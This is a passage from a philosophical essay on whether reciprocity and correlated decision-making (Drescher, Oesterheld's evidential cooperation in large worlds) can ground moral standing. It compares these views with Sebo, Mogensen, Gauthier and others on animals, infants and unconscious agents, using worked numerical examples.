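Moral philosophers also argue for counting far more beings than people usually do, but for other reasons. In *Moral Circle Explosion*, Sebo argues that we should give at least some moral consideration to quintillions of beings, including invertebrates and some AI systems. He is concerned with *moral standing*, which a being has if it matters morally for its own sake, whether or not it could ever do anything for us in return.

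Sebo argues partly from uncertainty. He assumes that sentience, the capacity for positive or negative experiences, is enough for moral standing, but nobody knows exactly which beings are sentient, and sentience may not even be necessary. He therefore recommends caution, observing that every generation so far has made serious moral mistakes and has more often excluded too many beings than too few.

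Suppose there are a quintillion tiny creatures, each with a one in a billion chance of being able to suffer. On average a billion of them can, and someone who accepts Sebo's reasoning has to take that seriously. An agent that relies on correlation instead considers how likely the creatures are to make choices linked to its own. If that probability is zero, reciprocity gives it no reason to consider their interests, whatever the chance that they can suffer.

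History gives such an agent some reason for caution. Sebo mentions arbitrary lines that people have drawn by race and sex. These lines excluded people who could reason and reciprocate, so they would count as arbitrary on correlational grounds too. But history contains no comparable case in which people realized that they had lost cooperation by excluding stones.

Sebo also argues that our duties grow with our impact, and that humans now affect and create far more beings than they used to, through activities such as factory farming, deforestation and AI development. On correlational grounds, growing power may instead reduce an agent's duties, because it makes the agent more likely to be the strongest.

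Even Sebo does not extend moral standing to everything. He says we may have a duty not to destroy either a person or a painting, but we owe the first duty to the person for her own sake and the second to the people who care about the painting. Among the theories he surveys, biocentrism extends standing to all living things, including plants, because they have biological needs, and ecocentrism extends it to species and ecosystems. Both are much broader than a criterion based on reciprocity, but neither gives a stone standing of its own.

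Equality in these theories also does not mean equal respect for everything. Sebo reports Peter Singer's view that equal interests deserve equal consideration, no matter whose they are. On this view, an elephant's suffering does not matter more in itself than a mouse's, but saving the elephant instead of the mouse may prevent more suffering. Shelly Kagan holds that the elephant's suffering also matters more in itself if elephants have a greater capacity for sentience or agency. Neither view gives weight to a stone that has no interests.

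A very wide moral circle can still require large sacrifices. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, criticise three recent books, including Sebo's *The Moral Circle*, for endorsing principles that invite a radical downgrading of human interests. They think all three books play down this implication and propose fairly conservative solutions. If Sebo's principles are correct, people may owe other beings a great deal, and the size of the sacrifice is not enough to refute those principles. But an agent that respects others only to advance its own goals has sufficient reason to stop when the sacrifice exceeds the expected return.

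An agent can accept both kinds of argument. If Sebo persuades a reciprocator that insects matter, their welfare becomes one of its goals, whether or not they can give anything in return. Other reciprocators that respect its goals then have some reason to spare insects, even if they don't care about them.

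## Where the boundary falls and how much each party counts

Any criterion based on correlation excludes stones, but an agent still has to decide which more capable beings to include. According to readers, Drescher excludes beings that make no choices, where choosing means weighing alternatives and picking one for the sake of a goal. Oesterheld includes only agents that cooperate superrationally, meaning that they cooperate because their choices correlate with others'. Cooperating for that reason requires choosing, so Drescher's criterion includes everyone that Oesterheld's does. The two criteria differ only on beings that choose but do not cooperate superrationally.

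### A chooser who always defects

Vera is a convinced causal decision theorist. In every donation game she weighs both letters, sees that D earns her more whatever the others do, and sends D. She falls within the chooser line because she weighs alternatives and acts for a goal, but outside the cooperator line because her choice never varies with anyone else's.

A reciprocator who counts Vera's interests gives up *c* and gets nothing in return. In Oesterheld's view, reciprocators lose nothing by leaving her out, because none of them has to fear being excluded for the same reason.

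The chooser line looks better if it determines only who is eligible for respect, not how much they get. Readers report that Drescher thinks an agent's treatment of the weak bears on how the strong treat it only to the extent that the two relations match. Vera faces the same two letters as the agent, but her decision does not follow the agent's, so on this reading her interests would be eligible but get no weight. Oesterheld cites pages 288 and 289 of *Good and Real* for the view that an agent gains more by helping those it correlates with more strongly. If Drescher's line works this way, the two proposals nearly agree.

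Rosa is another chooser who doesn't count as a cooperator. She helps everyone out of kindness and would do so whatever anyone else did. Her *q* is also zero. A reciprocator that ignores her interests keeps her help and loses nobody else's, so any reason to return her kindness has to come from something other than correlation.

In practice it is hard to tell who counts as a cooperator, because people who behave alike may reason differently. One player sends D because she has never met the argument for cooperating, though she would accept it at once. Another accepts the argument but has only played games in which *q* was 0.2, too low for cooperation to be worthwhile. She reasons exactly as a reciprocator does. If reciprocators excluded everyone with a record of defecting, they would exclude her, and each of them would face exclusion after a run of similar games. Reciprocators can exclude others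 without loss to themselves only if they judge agents by how they decide, not by what they have done so far.

A comment on the online essay *acausal normalcy* describes the cooperators as everyone who honestly tries to work out what cooperation requires and to stick to it. This definition automatically excludes anyone who tries to exploit the arrangement. Requiring only an honest attempt is sensible because hardly any agent recognises every other reciprocator, so a rule of respecting only those who respect all reciprocators would leave almost nobody to cooperate with.

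### Five conditions for joining

Some sincere cooperators cannot gain from anyone's help. Oesterheld lists five conditions that an agent must meet to benefit from cooperation across a multiverse.

1. It cares, at least to some extent, about the state of the world, and not only about its own mental states or actions.
2. It cares about what happens in places where other cooperators may be.
3. Other cooperators can work out its values in enough detail to act on them.
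4. They have some power to advance those values.
5. When everyone cooperates in this way, everyone ends up better off than without cooperation.

Oesterheld points out that few people ignore results altogether, so the first condition need not exclude people who think that some acts are wrong whatever their results. In the survey by Bourget and Chalmers, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers called themselves consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, while 44.1 per cent favoured an ethics of duty or virtue. Yet 68.2 per cent would divert a runaway trolley towards one person to save five. People who refuse to lie usually also want others to lie less, and distant agents can help bring that about.

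Where an agent's wishes apply matters more than whether they are noble. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* notes that we can do nothing for a distant agent that wants to eat ice cream. But if the agent wants our part of the universe to contain many green triangles because it finds that funny, we can make some.

The third condition raises a worry about how exact a helper's knowledge must be. Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile. A mind that shared all of them except our dislike of boredom might replay one excellent experience forever. Oesterheld accepts much of this but thinks a world of repetitive happiness would still be far better than one full of suffering, so rough knowledge is worth having. A helper also doesn't need to match the values of one particular species. If the values of evolved beings fill a fairly compact region, an attempt that gets one group's values slightly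 wrong will benefit another group with similar values. If they form small, widely separated clusters, such an attempt may benefit nobody.

His example for the fourth condition is the Namuhs, a flourishing species in another universe who think a great deal about correlated choices. They care only about Namuhs, and no Namuh could exist under our laws of physics, so nothing we do can matter to them. A civilisation of brilliant mathematicians who want only new and interesting theorems would be almost as hard to help, since they will probably find any theorem we could prove themselves.

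A game between two monarchs illustrates the fifth condition. A queen wants as many paperclips as possible, a king in another universe wants as many staples as possible, and each has 100 tons of steel. Any steel that one uses for the other's goal is lost to their own, so cooperation gains nothing. If instead the queen's steel made 20 per cent more staples than paperclips, and the king's made 20 per cent more paperclips than staples, each could work for the other and both would get the equivalent of 120 tons instead of 100. Oesterheld expects exact opposition, as in the first game, to be rare because most resources suit some goals better than others. Specialising can also make cooperation pointless, if each monarch gets better at making whichever product they make most.

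Leaving out the Namuhs passes the test for arbitrariness, because agents that reason the same way will leave out only those they can neither help nor harm, so nobody loses anything. The third and fourth conditions are easier to abuse because they come in degrees. For example, an agent that finds a stranger's values tedious to work out can persuade itself that those values are unknowable.

In *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, an explainer on evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), Chi and Aldred (2024) warn against a related policy. Under this policy, an agent cooperates only with those who know how to benefit it, regardless of whether it knows how to benefit them. If one agent adopts this policy, others are more likely to do the same. Chi and Aldred instead recommend cooperating if agents know enough about one another *on average* to make it worthwhile, since nobody knows in advance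 who will be good at helping whom.

### When agents resemble their own kind more

Oesterheld says that superrationality and correlation both come in degrees, so the boundary between cooperators and others is not sharp. For example, two AI systems built on the same decision theory may correlate more strongly than two humans do. An agent should therefore consider how strongly it correlates with each party, as well as whether it correlates at all.

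On the ladder with ten kinds of agent, a narrow criterion was never best, because *q* was the same between kinds as within them. Suppose instead that *q* is 0.9 within a kind and 0.3 between kinds, with *b* still 5 and *c* still 2. Helping another kind is worthwhile only if *q* exceeds 0.4.

| Rule | Average cost | Expected gain from others | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
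| Help only one's own kind | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Help all ten kinds | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.2 |

The narrow criterion now gives the best result, and the broad one does worse than helping nobody. The narrow criterion's exclusion is still arbitrary, though, since reciprocators end up denying one another respect. Each kind left the others out because their decisions were poor evidence of one another, not because anyone searched for a convenient description.

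Oesterheld leaves open to what extent superrational cooperators would form clusters of this sort. He says the question matters most if agents with the same values correlate especially strongly. He is also unsure whether it is always better to help those with whom one correlates more, since he derived that result for two agents who can help each other directly.

In longer chains, each agent can help one agent and be helped by a different one. Suppose Ada can help Bea, Bea can help Cy, and Cy can help Ada. The link between Ada and Cy is 0.9, but each has a link of only 0.1 with Bea. Ada should apparently help Bea, because this makes it likelier that Cy will help Ada, which is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 to her, while she gives up only 2. But only Bea can help Cy, and her choices hardly follow his, so he has no such reason to help Ada. Once Ada realises this, Cy's position no longer looks like hers,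 and her link with him falls.

### When like-valued agents share a goal

In the example with ten kinds, each player cared only about her own money, so the weak link between kinds affected whether to help the other kinds, but the strong link within a kind did not. If agents of one kind instead share a goal, each gains whenever another of them works for it, so strong links within the kind become a reason against helping other kinds.

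Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each agent can either take $1 for its own values or produce $3 and split it evenly among the values of all million agents. Your choice makes each other agent with your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same, and each agent with different values 0.1 points more likely. The table gives the expected amounts that go to your values.

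| Source of the money | You take $1 | You share $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Your own act | $1.00 | $0.03 |
| 9,999 others with your values | $20.00 | $0.60 |
| 990,000 agents with other values | $0 | $29.70 |
| Total | $21.00 | $30.33 |

Sharing is better, even though your influence on agents with other values is only half as strong as your influence on agents who share yours. With these figures, sharing would stop being better if the weaker influence fell below about 0.07 percentage points, roughly a third of the stronger one.

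The ratio matters more than the absolute strength of either link. Let *s* be the link with an agent that shares your values and *d* the link with one that does not. In a large population, your own act hardly affects the total. By refusing to help, you can expect like-valued agents to save *c* for your goal with strength *s*. By helping, you can expect other agents to give *b* to it with strength *d*. If each set of values receives about as much help as it gives, helping is better when

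*d*/*s* > *c*/*b*.

With *b* at 5 and *c* at 2, the ratio must exceed 0.4. Links of 0.9 and 0.3 favour the narrow criterion, since their ratio is a third. But links of 0.6 and 0.3 favour the broad one, although 0.3 would be too weak for a player who cared only about her own money. Links of 0.006 and 0.003 would also favour the broad criterion if the population were large enough.

Agents with rare values may not gain even then. In the model of a million agents, if fewer than about a thousand share your values, your dollar is worth more to them than what they can expect from everyone else's sharing. Chi and Aldred acknowledge that their model does not capture how this would change such agents' behaviour. They call the ratio highly contested and take no joint position on it, though Chi thinks it is high enough for cooperation. If values and decision methods are largely independent, as Oesterheld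 thinks, the ratio would be close to 1.

### The cost of putting someone on the wrong side

A criterion can be right in principle and still work badly because agents misjudge who meets it. Suppose an agent counts only choosers but mistakes a share *e* of the *R* reciprocators it deals with for beings that make no choices. If similar agents make such mistakes at the same rate, and the agent is as likely as anyone to be their victim, its gain falls to

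*R*(1 − *e*)(*qb* − *c*).

With *R* at 10, *e* at 0.2, and *q* at 0.6, this comes to 8 instead of 10. Respecting everything would avoid the mistake, but with *M* things that cannot reciprocate, such as stones, it is worth 10 − 2*M*, so it beats the flawed choosers-only rule only if *M* is below 1. Even if the agent misjudged half the reciprocators, respecting everything would be better only if *M* were below 2.5.

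The same arithmetic applies to the choice between the chooser line and the cooperator line. It is usually easier to see that someone chooses than to find out why. Suppose an agent can identify choosers perfectly but misses 20 per cent of cooperators. With ten cooperators and *D* committed defectors, the cooperator line yields 8 and the chooser line yields 10 − 2*D*, so the chooser line is better only if there is less than one committed defector for every ten cooperators. If *q* were 0.9 and *b* were 20, missing two of the ten cooperators would lose 32, and the chooser line would be better with up to 15 defectors.

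The agent can also judge doubtful cases one at a time, using the same threshold as for an unseen agent. With the usual payoffs, it should include a doubtful being only if the probability that the being is a reciprocator exceeds two thirds. With *q* at 0.9 and *b* at 20, a probability above one ninth is enough.

An agent may do better to investigate first. If the probability is one half, including the being without investigating has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 2 = −0.5, and excluding it has an expected value of 0. An agent that could find out for certain would include the being half the time and gain 1 each time it did, so finding out is worth up to 0.5.

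These figures assume that all mistakes are honest. An agent may be quicker to doubt that others can reason when they own something it wants. Similar agents will then be quicker to doubt its ability to reason when it owns something they want, and it will lose more than these figures suggest.

The sums also assume that helping each beneficiary takes separate resources, which fits a ladder better than a multiverse. An agent that cooperates with distant strangers mostly advances goals rather than helping particular individuals. If it makes its region more beautiful for the sake of distant cooperators who love art, distant defectors who love art also benefit, with no extra effort. Excluding the defectors then only means not counting them when deciding how much weight to give art.

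### A single goal for all cooperators

To decide how much each goal should matter, Oesterheld proposes that every cooperator pursue the same *compromise utility function*. This is a weighted sum of all their utility functions, where a utility function gives each outcome a number so that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. For *n* cooperators, the compromise function *u*\* has the form

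*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where λ₁ is the weight on the first agent's goals, and so on.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives the reason for using a sum. Suppose that whenever every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise function also ranks it at least as high. If two gambles give everyone the same expected utility, the function must then rank them equally, so its ranking depends only on the cooperators' utilities. The expected utility of a mixture of gambles is the average of their expected utilities, weighted by probability. The compromise function can have this property for every mixture only if it adds up the cooperators' utilities with fixed weights. These weights need not be negative, because the function never goes against a preference that all the cooperators share.

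The theorem does not determine the weights, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on its own goals. Oesterheld argues that favouring oneself wastes gains. Suppose each of two matched agents can keep 10 units for itself or give 11 to the other. If each counts its own goals 1.2 times as much, keeping is worth 12 to it and giving is worth 11, so each keeps its 10 units. With equal weights, both would give and each would get 11.

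That argument depends on the two agents being certain to choose alike. If *q* is 0.6, giving raises an agent's expected return by only 6.6, so the agent should keep the 10. Helping when *qb* exceeds *c* gives another agent's gain *q* times the weight of one's own. Where many agents share each goal, the weight is about *d*/*s*. Equal weights therefore make sense if an agent correlates as closely with those who have different values as with those who share its own. Oesterheld acknowledges that many of his arguments assume perfect correlation.

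In *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, Finnveden models how much more weight such cooperation gives to beneficiaries with different values. He tentatively estimates that it leads to "something like 1.5-10x more" concern for them. He thinks that also cooperating with distant misaligned AI systems would not add much.

### Weights that leave everyone better off

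Equal weights are meaningful only once everyone's utility is on a common scale. Oesterheld illustrates the problem with three players who own cakes of two flavours and can send one another any amount of cake without talking.

| Player | Worth of a strawberry cake | Worth of a vanilla cake | Owns at first | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla (worth 5) |
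| 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 vanilla (worth 3) | 1 strawberry (worth 4) |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 strawberry (worth 1) | 2 vanilla (worth 2) |

Everyone prefers the result in the last column to what they had. But if the players maximise the sum of these numbers, they will give all the strawberry cake to player 2 and all the vanilla to player 1, and player 3 will lose the only cake he had. Multiplying player 2's numbers by 100 would not change her preferences, but the players would then give her everything. Doubling player 3's numbers would produce a tie between him and player 1 over the vanilla, so the sum would no longer determine how to divide it between them.

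One common scale assigns 0 to each agent's worst outcome and 1 to its best. Oesterheld objects that some agents would then do better without any compromise. If a millionaire and a beggar count equally, the millionaire spends half her resources on the beggar's wishes and receives little in return. A similar problem can arise between two equally rich agents if one wants something that is hardly ever attainable and the other can easily get what he wants, because nearly every decision will favour the second. An agent that adopts this scale because it expects to benefit learns little about what agents that would lose from it will do.

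He therefore aims for *equal gains*, with weights chosen so that each party expects the same improvement from the compromise. For agent *i*, the simplest measure of this improvement is

E[*uᵢ* | everyone pursues *u*\*] − E[*uᵢ* | no compromise],

where E stands for the expected value. Agents still have to compare utilities to know whether their gains are equal, but if they get the comparison wrong, everyone still gains something. It is less clear what "no compromise" should mean. An agent might instead compare the outcome with what it expects if it alone stays out, or with whatever its decision theory implies will happen if it defects.

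Oesterheld also thinks the gains to each set of values should probably rise with the resources its holders contribute. Otherwise someone with very common values could leave the work to others who share them. He considers *variance voting* a promising method. It scales utility functions so that each varies by the same amount across the possible outcomes, which gives every party equal voting power under certain assumptions.

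Weights based on contributions favour the rich, but an agent that did not yet know whether it would be the millionaire or the beggar might prefer to count both people's wishes equally. Harsanyi supported equal weights with an argument of this kind. The right weights therefore depend partly on how much the agents already know, as another of Oesterheld's cake examples shows.

Two agents will each control a cake machine, and both machines will make the same flavour, either strawberry or vanilla. One agent values strawberry at 2 and vanilla at 1, and the other has the opposite tastes. Each can press one button to receive one cake or another to send the other agent 1.2 cakes. Before they learn the flavour, when both are equally likely, each expects 1.5 without a compromise. If they give both agents' interests equal weight, each expects 2.2, because all the cake will go to whoever likes it more.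 Once they learn that the machines make vanilla, the strawberry lover will want new weights that give her a share. But if the agents always readjusted the weights like this, each would expect only 1.8, so both do better by committing to the original weights.

### Unequal partners

Real cooperators differ in more than their preferences. Lukas Gloor's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (2018), which discusses the practical implications of multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), lists other differences that could affect who gains.

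| What differs | How it can matter |
|---|---|
| How common a set of values is | Some have far more supporters among cooperators |
| The cost of joining | Some agents have to abandon more of their plans, or dislike risk more |
| How easily cooperation comes to mind | Agents whose aims clash with others' may think of it sooner |
| Knowledge of other values | In a world where everyone agrees, people see few alternatives |
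| How well others know one's values | Simple values are easier to guess than local ones |
| Ease of benefiting | Some goals are much easier to advance than others |
| Stage of civilisation | Later civilisations may contain more agents who reason this way |
| Expertise | Agents often know most about work that serves their own goals |
| Pull of the majority | Minorities may favour whatever has high status |

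Gloor thinks these differences make cooperation messy but do not rule it out. Agents can all choose the general method that would produce the largest gains if everyone used it, even though following it leads them to act differently. But he warns about agents who think they are following an impartial method when they are choosing based on their own position. He calls this *superrationalizing*, a word Oesterheld also uses for people who decide that clearer thinking would lead strangers to share their values.

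Gloor imagines Straightforwardists, who want what most cooperators want, and Complicatedists, whose goals are unpopular and hard to advance. A Straightforwardist may decide that rough reasoning about other people's values is good enough, and expect others to decide the same. But she accepts rough reasoning because it suits her, and it does not suit Complicatedists. A Complicatedist may make the opposite mistake by devoting all his effort to an even more obscure set of values, hoping that others will take similar care of his. But most cooperators do not share the concern he is acting on.

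These differences are also a reason not to commit to weights in advance. An agent that already suspects it will be on the winning side cannot expect agents that suspect the opposite to make the same commitment. Gloor therefore doubts that updateless weights would work for people, who usually have some idea of how popular their values are. He presents his views as a starting point for discussion, and the published version carries a warning that it is half-baked and unpolished.

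Gloor also gives a practical argument against including as many sets of values as possible. Learning what each one requires takes effort, and an agent that considers three hundred can give each less attention than one that considers three. Suppose, for illustration, that the *n*th most familiar set of values takes 1 unit of effort to study and brings a gain of 10/*n*. The gain from the eleventh is then smaller than the effort of studying it. Gloor recommends concentrating on values that we know from experience. He thinks this choice is not arbitrary, because distant civilisations can do the same with the values they know.

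That works for values that are familiar somewhere, but values that are rare everywhere may get no help. To avoid this, Gloor suggests that an agent could occasionally pick an unfamiliar set of values at random, with a probability that reflects how common it is, and spend some time finding out how to advance it. If many agents did this, even rare values would get some attention, and no agent would have to study them all.

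## Animals, infants and others who cannot reciprocate

A compromise between reciprocators gives weight to their goals, whether common or rare. A fish isn't a party to the compromise, so its pain gets no weight of its own, however severe. The same seems true of a newborn baby or someone with advanced dementia. The main moral objection to choosing beneficiaries by reciprocity is that it leaves out beings that can suffer and cannot defend themselves.

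Oesterheld concedes the point. He imagines Alice, a consistent causal decision theorist who defects even against her own copy. A reciprocator gains nothing by helping her, and he asks whether that makes her morally irrelevant, regardless of how conscious she is or how much she can suffer. Many philosophers reason as Alice does, and he cares about their welfare for its own sake. He feels the same about young children and animals, few or none of whom reason superrationally. He concludes that superrationality and ordinary morality "disagree strongly on who is morally relevant".

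### Torturing a fish

In an online discussion, a reader of Drescher's book argued about this with a critic who had not yet read it. The critic asked what it could mean to decide that a fish has no moral status. If it meant that people may torture fish, even for some small useful purpose, for example by overstimulating the pain centres in their brains, the critic thought the decision was wrong. The critic held that suffering has moral weight and did not think it obvious that symmetries between agents have any.

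The reader replied that, on Drescher's account, denying a fish moral status means saying that an agent should not count the fish's pain against an option. Whether that is correct depends on what else would be true if the agent reasoned that way. If I thought it best to kill beings weaker than me, stronger beings would think it best to kill me, insofar as their position relative to me matches mine relative to my victims. The reader didn't work through the case of the fish, but thought the answer depended on what our reasons for hurting it would imply.

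The case is difficult because humans differ from fish in more than strength. Suppose someone hurts a fish for a small gain. One description is that a strong being has hurt a weak one. A human could also be the victim of such an act, because humans are weak compared with some possible beings. Another description is that a being that makes choices has hurt one that makes none, and no being that makes choices can be the victim of that.

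Whether this argument applies depends on the agent's actual reason for hurting the fish. If she would hurt it even if it could think about cooperation, because it is weak and she wants the result, then she should expect stronger beings who think like her to hurt her when it suits them. If she would stop, her treatment of ordinary fish is little evidence of how anyone will treat her. But the fish suffers just as much in both cases, and the argument gives an agent who tortures only beings that make no choices no reason to expect harm in return. The reply therefore does not answer the critic's objection.

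Perhaps fish do make choices. In the *Transcript* of his 2009 talk, Drescher illustrates choice with a simple virtual creature that has fruit on one side and a cliff on the other. The creature works out what would happen if it moved each way, prefers the fruit, and moves towards it. A fish that looks for food and avoids predators might do the same, or it might just turn by reflex without considering any alternative. But even if a fish does make choices, its decisions don't follow ours, so its link strength is zero and it gets no weight.

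A much stronger mind might see human deliberation as equally crude. If its decisions are not linked to ours, sparing fish gives us no reason to expect that it will spare us. If they are linked, it has a reason to respect us that we do not have to respect fish, so its relation to us differs from ours to fish. But this argument depends on the stronger mind reasoning carefully. It might instead follow a rougher rule, such as ignoring any mind much simpler than its own, and people who ignore fish might be following the same rule.

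Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman thinks there is a one in five chance that she will be at the mercy of a stronger mind with some trivial use for her pain. She gives a one in ten chance that such minds and people like her decide by the same rough rule, in which case *q* is 0.6, and she values escaping torture at 100 units. Sparing fish from trivial cruelty is then worth

0.2 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2

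to her, so she should not torture a fish for anything worth less than that. This may be enough to rule out the critic's example. But a woman who lives on fish would give up far more than 1.2 units by sparing them. If she were sure that no stronger mind could ever reach her, the return would be zero.

### Infants and people who lose the ability to choose

Infants are in a different position from fish because every adult human was once an infant. When a woman decides how to treat a baby who can do nothing for her, her decision mirrors the one that adults once made about her. The generations form a donation ladder, in which each cares for the next.

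However, she already knows from having survived that those adults looked after her, so her choice gives her hardly any new evidence about what they did. Drescher thinks she has a reason to help anyway. In the *Transcript*, he describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The benefactor simulates what the chooser would do on seeing a million dollars in the large box, and puts the money there only if the simulated chooser leaves behind the $1,000 in the other box. Drescher would leave the $1,000 even while looking at the million, because if he took both boxes, the million would not have been there. He says helping others after one's own benefactors have already helped is analogous.

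He admits that this conclusion is too counterintuitive to establish in a short talk. An updateless agent would also reach it, because it would have chosen a policy of caring for infants before knowing how its own infancy went. But an evidential decision theorist who considers only what her act is now evidence for would not reach it, so she needs another reason to care for infants.

One reason to respect a baby's interests is that she will probably be able to reciprocate later. An injury to a baby can harm the adult she grows into, and the broad criterion counts that adult's interests. This reasoning protects babies from lasting injuries but not from a painless death, because the adult who would have suffered the loss never exists. It also gives no protection to a baby who is certain to die young.

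People with dementia are easier to include, because anyone might become one of them. Suppose a man thinks he has a one in four chance of ending his life unable to make choices, and that good care would then be worth 100 units to him. Providing such care for someone else now would reduce his own welfare by 10 units. If *q* between his choice and younger people's later choices is 0.6, caring is worth 0.25 × 0.6 × 100 = 15 units to him, more than the 10 he gives up. It stops being worthwhile when his chance of needing care falls below one in six. This argument does not extend to fish, because he has no chance of becoming one.

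Some humans, however, have never been able to make choices and never will be. No reciprocator has been in their position or can expect to be, so correlation gives an agent no more reason to respect them than to respect fish. Moral philosophers have long cited such people to argue against tying moral standing to reason. According to this *argument from marginal cases*, we do not deny standing to humans who cannot reason, so we cannot consistently deny it to animals for being unable to reason.

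In *Fellow Creatures*, the Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard criticises the argument from marginal cases, though she does not think that humans matter more than other animals. She holds that moral standing belongs to the subject of a life, considered apart from any particular time in it, so a baby and the adult she becomes have a single standing. A reciprocator could take the same view of lives and count the baby as an early stage of a fellow reciprocator, but this does not help someone who is unable to reciprocate at any stage of life.

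### Agents that may feel nothing

Reciprocity can also include beings that a criterion based on suffering would leave out. In Oesterheld's example *Computable consequentialists*, Luca believes that people in computable universes feel nothing, but he still has reason to promote their values. Oesterheld points out that calculating conditional probabilities does not require sentience. He doubts Luca's theory of consciousness, but the example only requires that Luca believe it.

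Suppose Luca also keeps a fish and is sure that it feels pain. Reciprocity gives him a reason to make sacrifices for people he considers unconscious, but no reason to improve the fish's life. He will probably look after it anyway because he mainly cares about conscious experience, but that concern comes from his own goals.

This result looks perverse if moral standing depends on sentience, which some philosophers deny. Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, argues that a being can have moral standing either because its life can go well or badly for it or because it is autonomous. His example is Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what to do, judges reasons fairly accurately, knows enough about the world, and acts on her own judgement, and nobody has manipulated her into her values. None of this implies that she has emotions or feels pleasure or pain. He thinks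 that if she lacks all such feelings, nothing can be good or bad for her, because nothing can be good for someone if it leaves them emotionally indifferent.

Mogensen thinks we can wrong someone whom nothing can harm or benefit, because some duties to people do not depend on their welfare. For example, it is wrong to slip meat into a vegan housemate's lentil stew, even if the protein would do her good, and even if she avoids meat for moral reasons and not for her own sake. He also uses the philosopher David Chalmers's example of Vulcans, who are conscious, think and have goals but never feel joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. He argues that it would be monstrous to kill any number of them to give a hamster a berry.

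Consciousness alone does not seem to explain why the Vulcans matter. Mogensen imagines a sea creature whose only experience is a single low, muffled tone. He doubts that it matters much more than a similar creature with no experiences. The Vulcans' autonomy is a better explanation.

This doesn't settle the status of the people Luca has in mind, who on his theory have no experiences. Mogensen is more tentative about whether an autonomous being must be conscious. One argument for requiring consciousness draws on blindsight, in which patients can guess reliably about objects in a part of their visual field where they see nothing. Such patients do not seem justified in believing that the objects are there. If justified belief based on perception requires experience, then beings without experiences could hardly be rational enough to govern themselves. But Mogensen also worries that valuing autonomy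 only in conscious beings would amount to prejudice against unconscious ones.

In *Agential value*, Delon holds that only beings with welfare have moral status, but that agency is enough for welfare even without sentience. He thinks it can be good for an agent to achieve its aims, or to plan, explore and play. Mogensen denies that anything can be good for an agent without feelings, but agrees that such an agent can matter morally. Both apply their views to AI systems, which might have goals and plans without being able to suffer.

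These views partly resemble Drescher's, which includes only beings that choose. But Artemis keeps her standing even if she defects in every game, whereas a reciprocator loses nothing by ignoring a committed defector.

| Being | Sentience view | Mogensen | Delon | Reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fish that feels pain | Counts | Counts | Counts | No weight of its own |
| Alice, who defects against her copy | Counts | Counts | Counts | No weight of its own |
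| An Artemis without feelings who always defects | Does not count | Counts | Counts | No weight of its own |
| The people in Luca's computable universes, if they are unconscious | Do not count | Depends on whether autonomy requires consciousness | Count | Count |

Whether someone is able to benefit or is merely autonomous can make a large practical difference. Mogensen points out that someone who asks for money for food has a claim on us that someone who asks for money to give to her church does not, even if her church matters more to her than eating. An agent that reasons from correlation has no basis for this distinction, because it helps another reciprocator with whatever that reciprocator wants.

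### Contracts with those who have nothing to offer

Contractarians, who ground morality in an agreement that benefits everyone who makes it, face much the same objection. The philosopher David Gauthier imagines people who know who they are and what advantages they have, and bargain only to get more of what they want. He argues that they would do best to become people who keep such bargains, because others would then be willing to cooperate with them.

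Gauthier puts one limit on how people may treat one another before they bargain, which he calls the *Lockean proviso*. Nobody may leave another person worse off than if the two had never interacted, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves by the same standard. If two people are stranded on an island, each may pick wild fruit as fast as she can, since alone she would have had all of it. But neither may take vegetables the other has grown, because without the other there would have been no vegetables.

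Gauthier's agreement limits only how people who want to cooperate may treat each other. A cow has nothing to bargain with, so the agreement places no limit on what people may do to her. Critics object that he makes the consideration someone receives depend on their power, and allows any treatment of those who are powerless and unloved.

Correlation protects weak people better than Gauthier's bargain does, as long as they can make choices, because the strong may meet someone stronger. But neither theory directly protects beings that will never make choices.

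Other contract theorists change the terms of the agreement. John Rawls's parties do not know who they will be, and T. M. Scanlon asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject, which builds in some concern for others from the start. One could go further than Rawls and suppose that the parties do not know whether they will be humans or fish, which would give them reason to agree to rules that protect fish. But no human reciprocator has ever been uncertain whether it was a fish, so none has ever been able to benefit from such an agreement. Agents who might never have existed face the same problem, because they too can only agree once they know the outcome.

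A theory can also give different beings different kinds of standing. Mogensen draws on Warren Quinn's distinction between a morality of respect, which protects rational agents' authority over their own lives, and a morality of humanity, which concerns welfare. Many animals fall only under the morality of humanity. The distinction can explain why painlessly killing a person against her wishes is seriously wrong whether she is young or old, happy or depressed. It is wrong mainly because it overrides her authority over her own life, and that authority does not vary with how much happiness she has ahead of her.

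Reciprocity produces something like the morality of respect, but only for agents whose choices are linked to one's own, and it produces nothing like the morality of humanity. A contractarian or reciprocator who wants to protect fish therefore has to justify doing so on other grounds.

### Protection through other people's values

Oesterheld observes that most people care at least somewhat about the welfare of other animals, so an agent that respects people's goals has a reason to spare animals, just as it might spare a mountain for another reciprocator's sake. The art lover in his opening example lives in a world that may include blood sports and miserable wild animals. Agents elsewhere dislike this suffering, so she has reason to relieve it for their sake.

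In a compromise utility function, how much each reciprocator minds a fish's pain is multiplied by the weight on that reciprocator's goals, and the sum of these products is the weight on the fish's pain. Suppose ten reciprocators with equal weights are considering a practice that hurts fish. Those who don't care about fish each gain 2 from it, and those who do each lose 4 overall.

| Reciprocators who care about fish | Gain to the rest | Loss to those who care | What the compromise recommends |
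|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | Continue |
| 2 | 16 | 8 | Continue |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | Stop |
| 10 | 0 | 40 | Stop |

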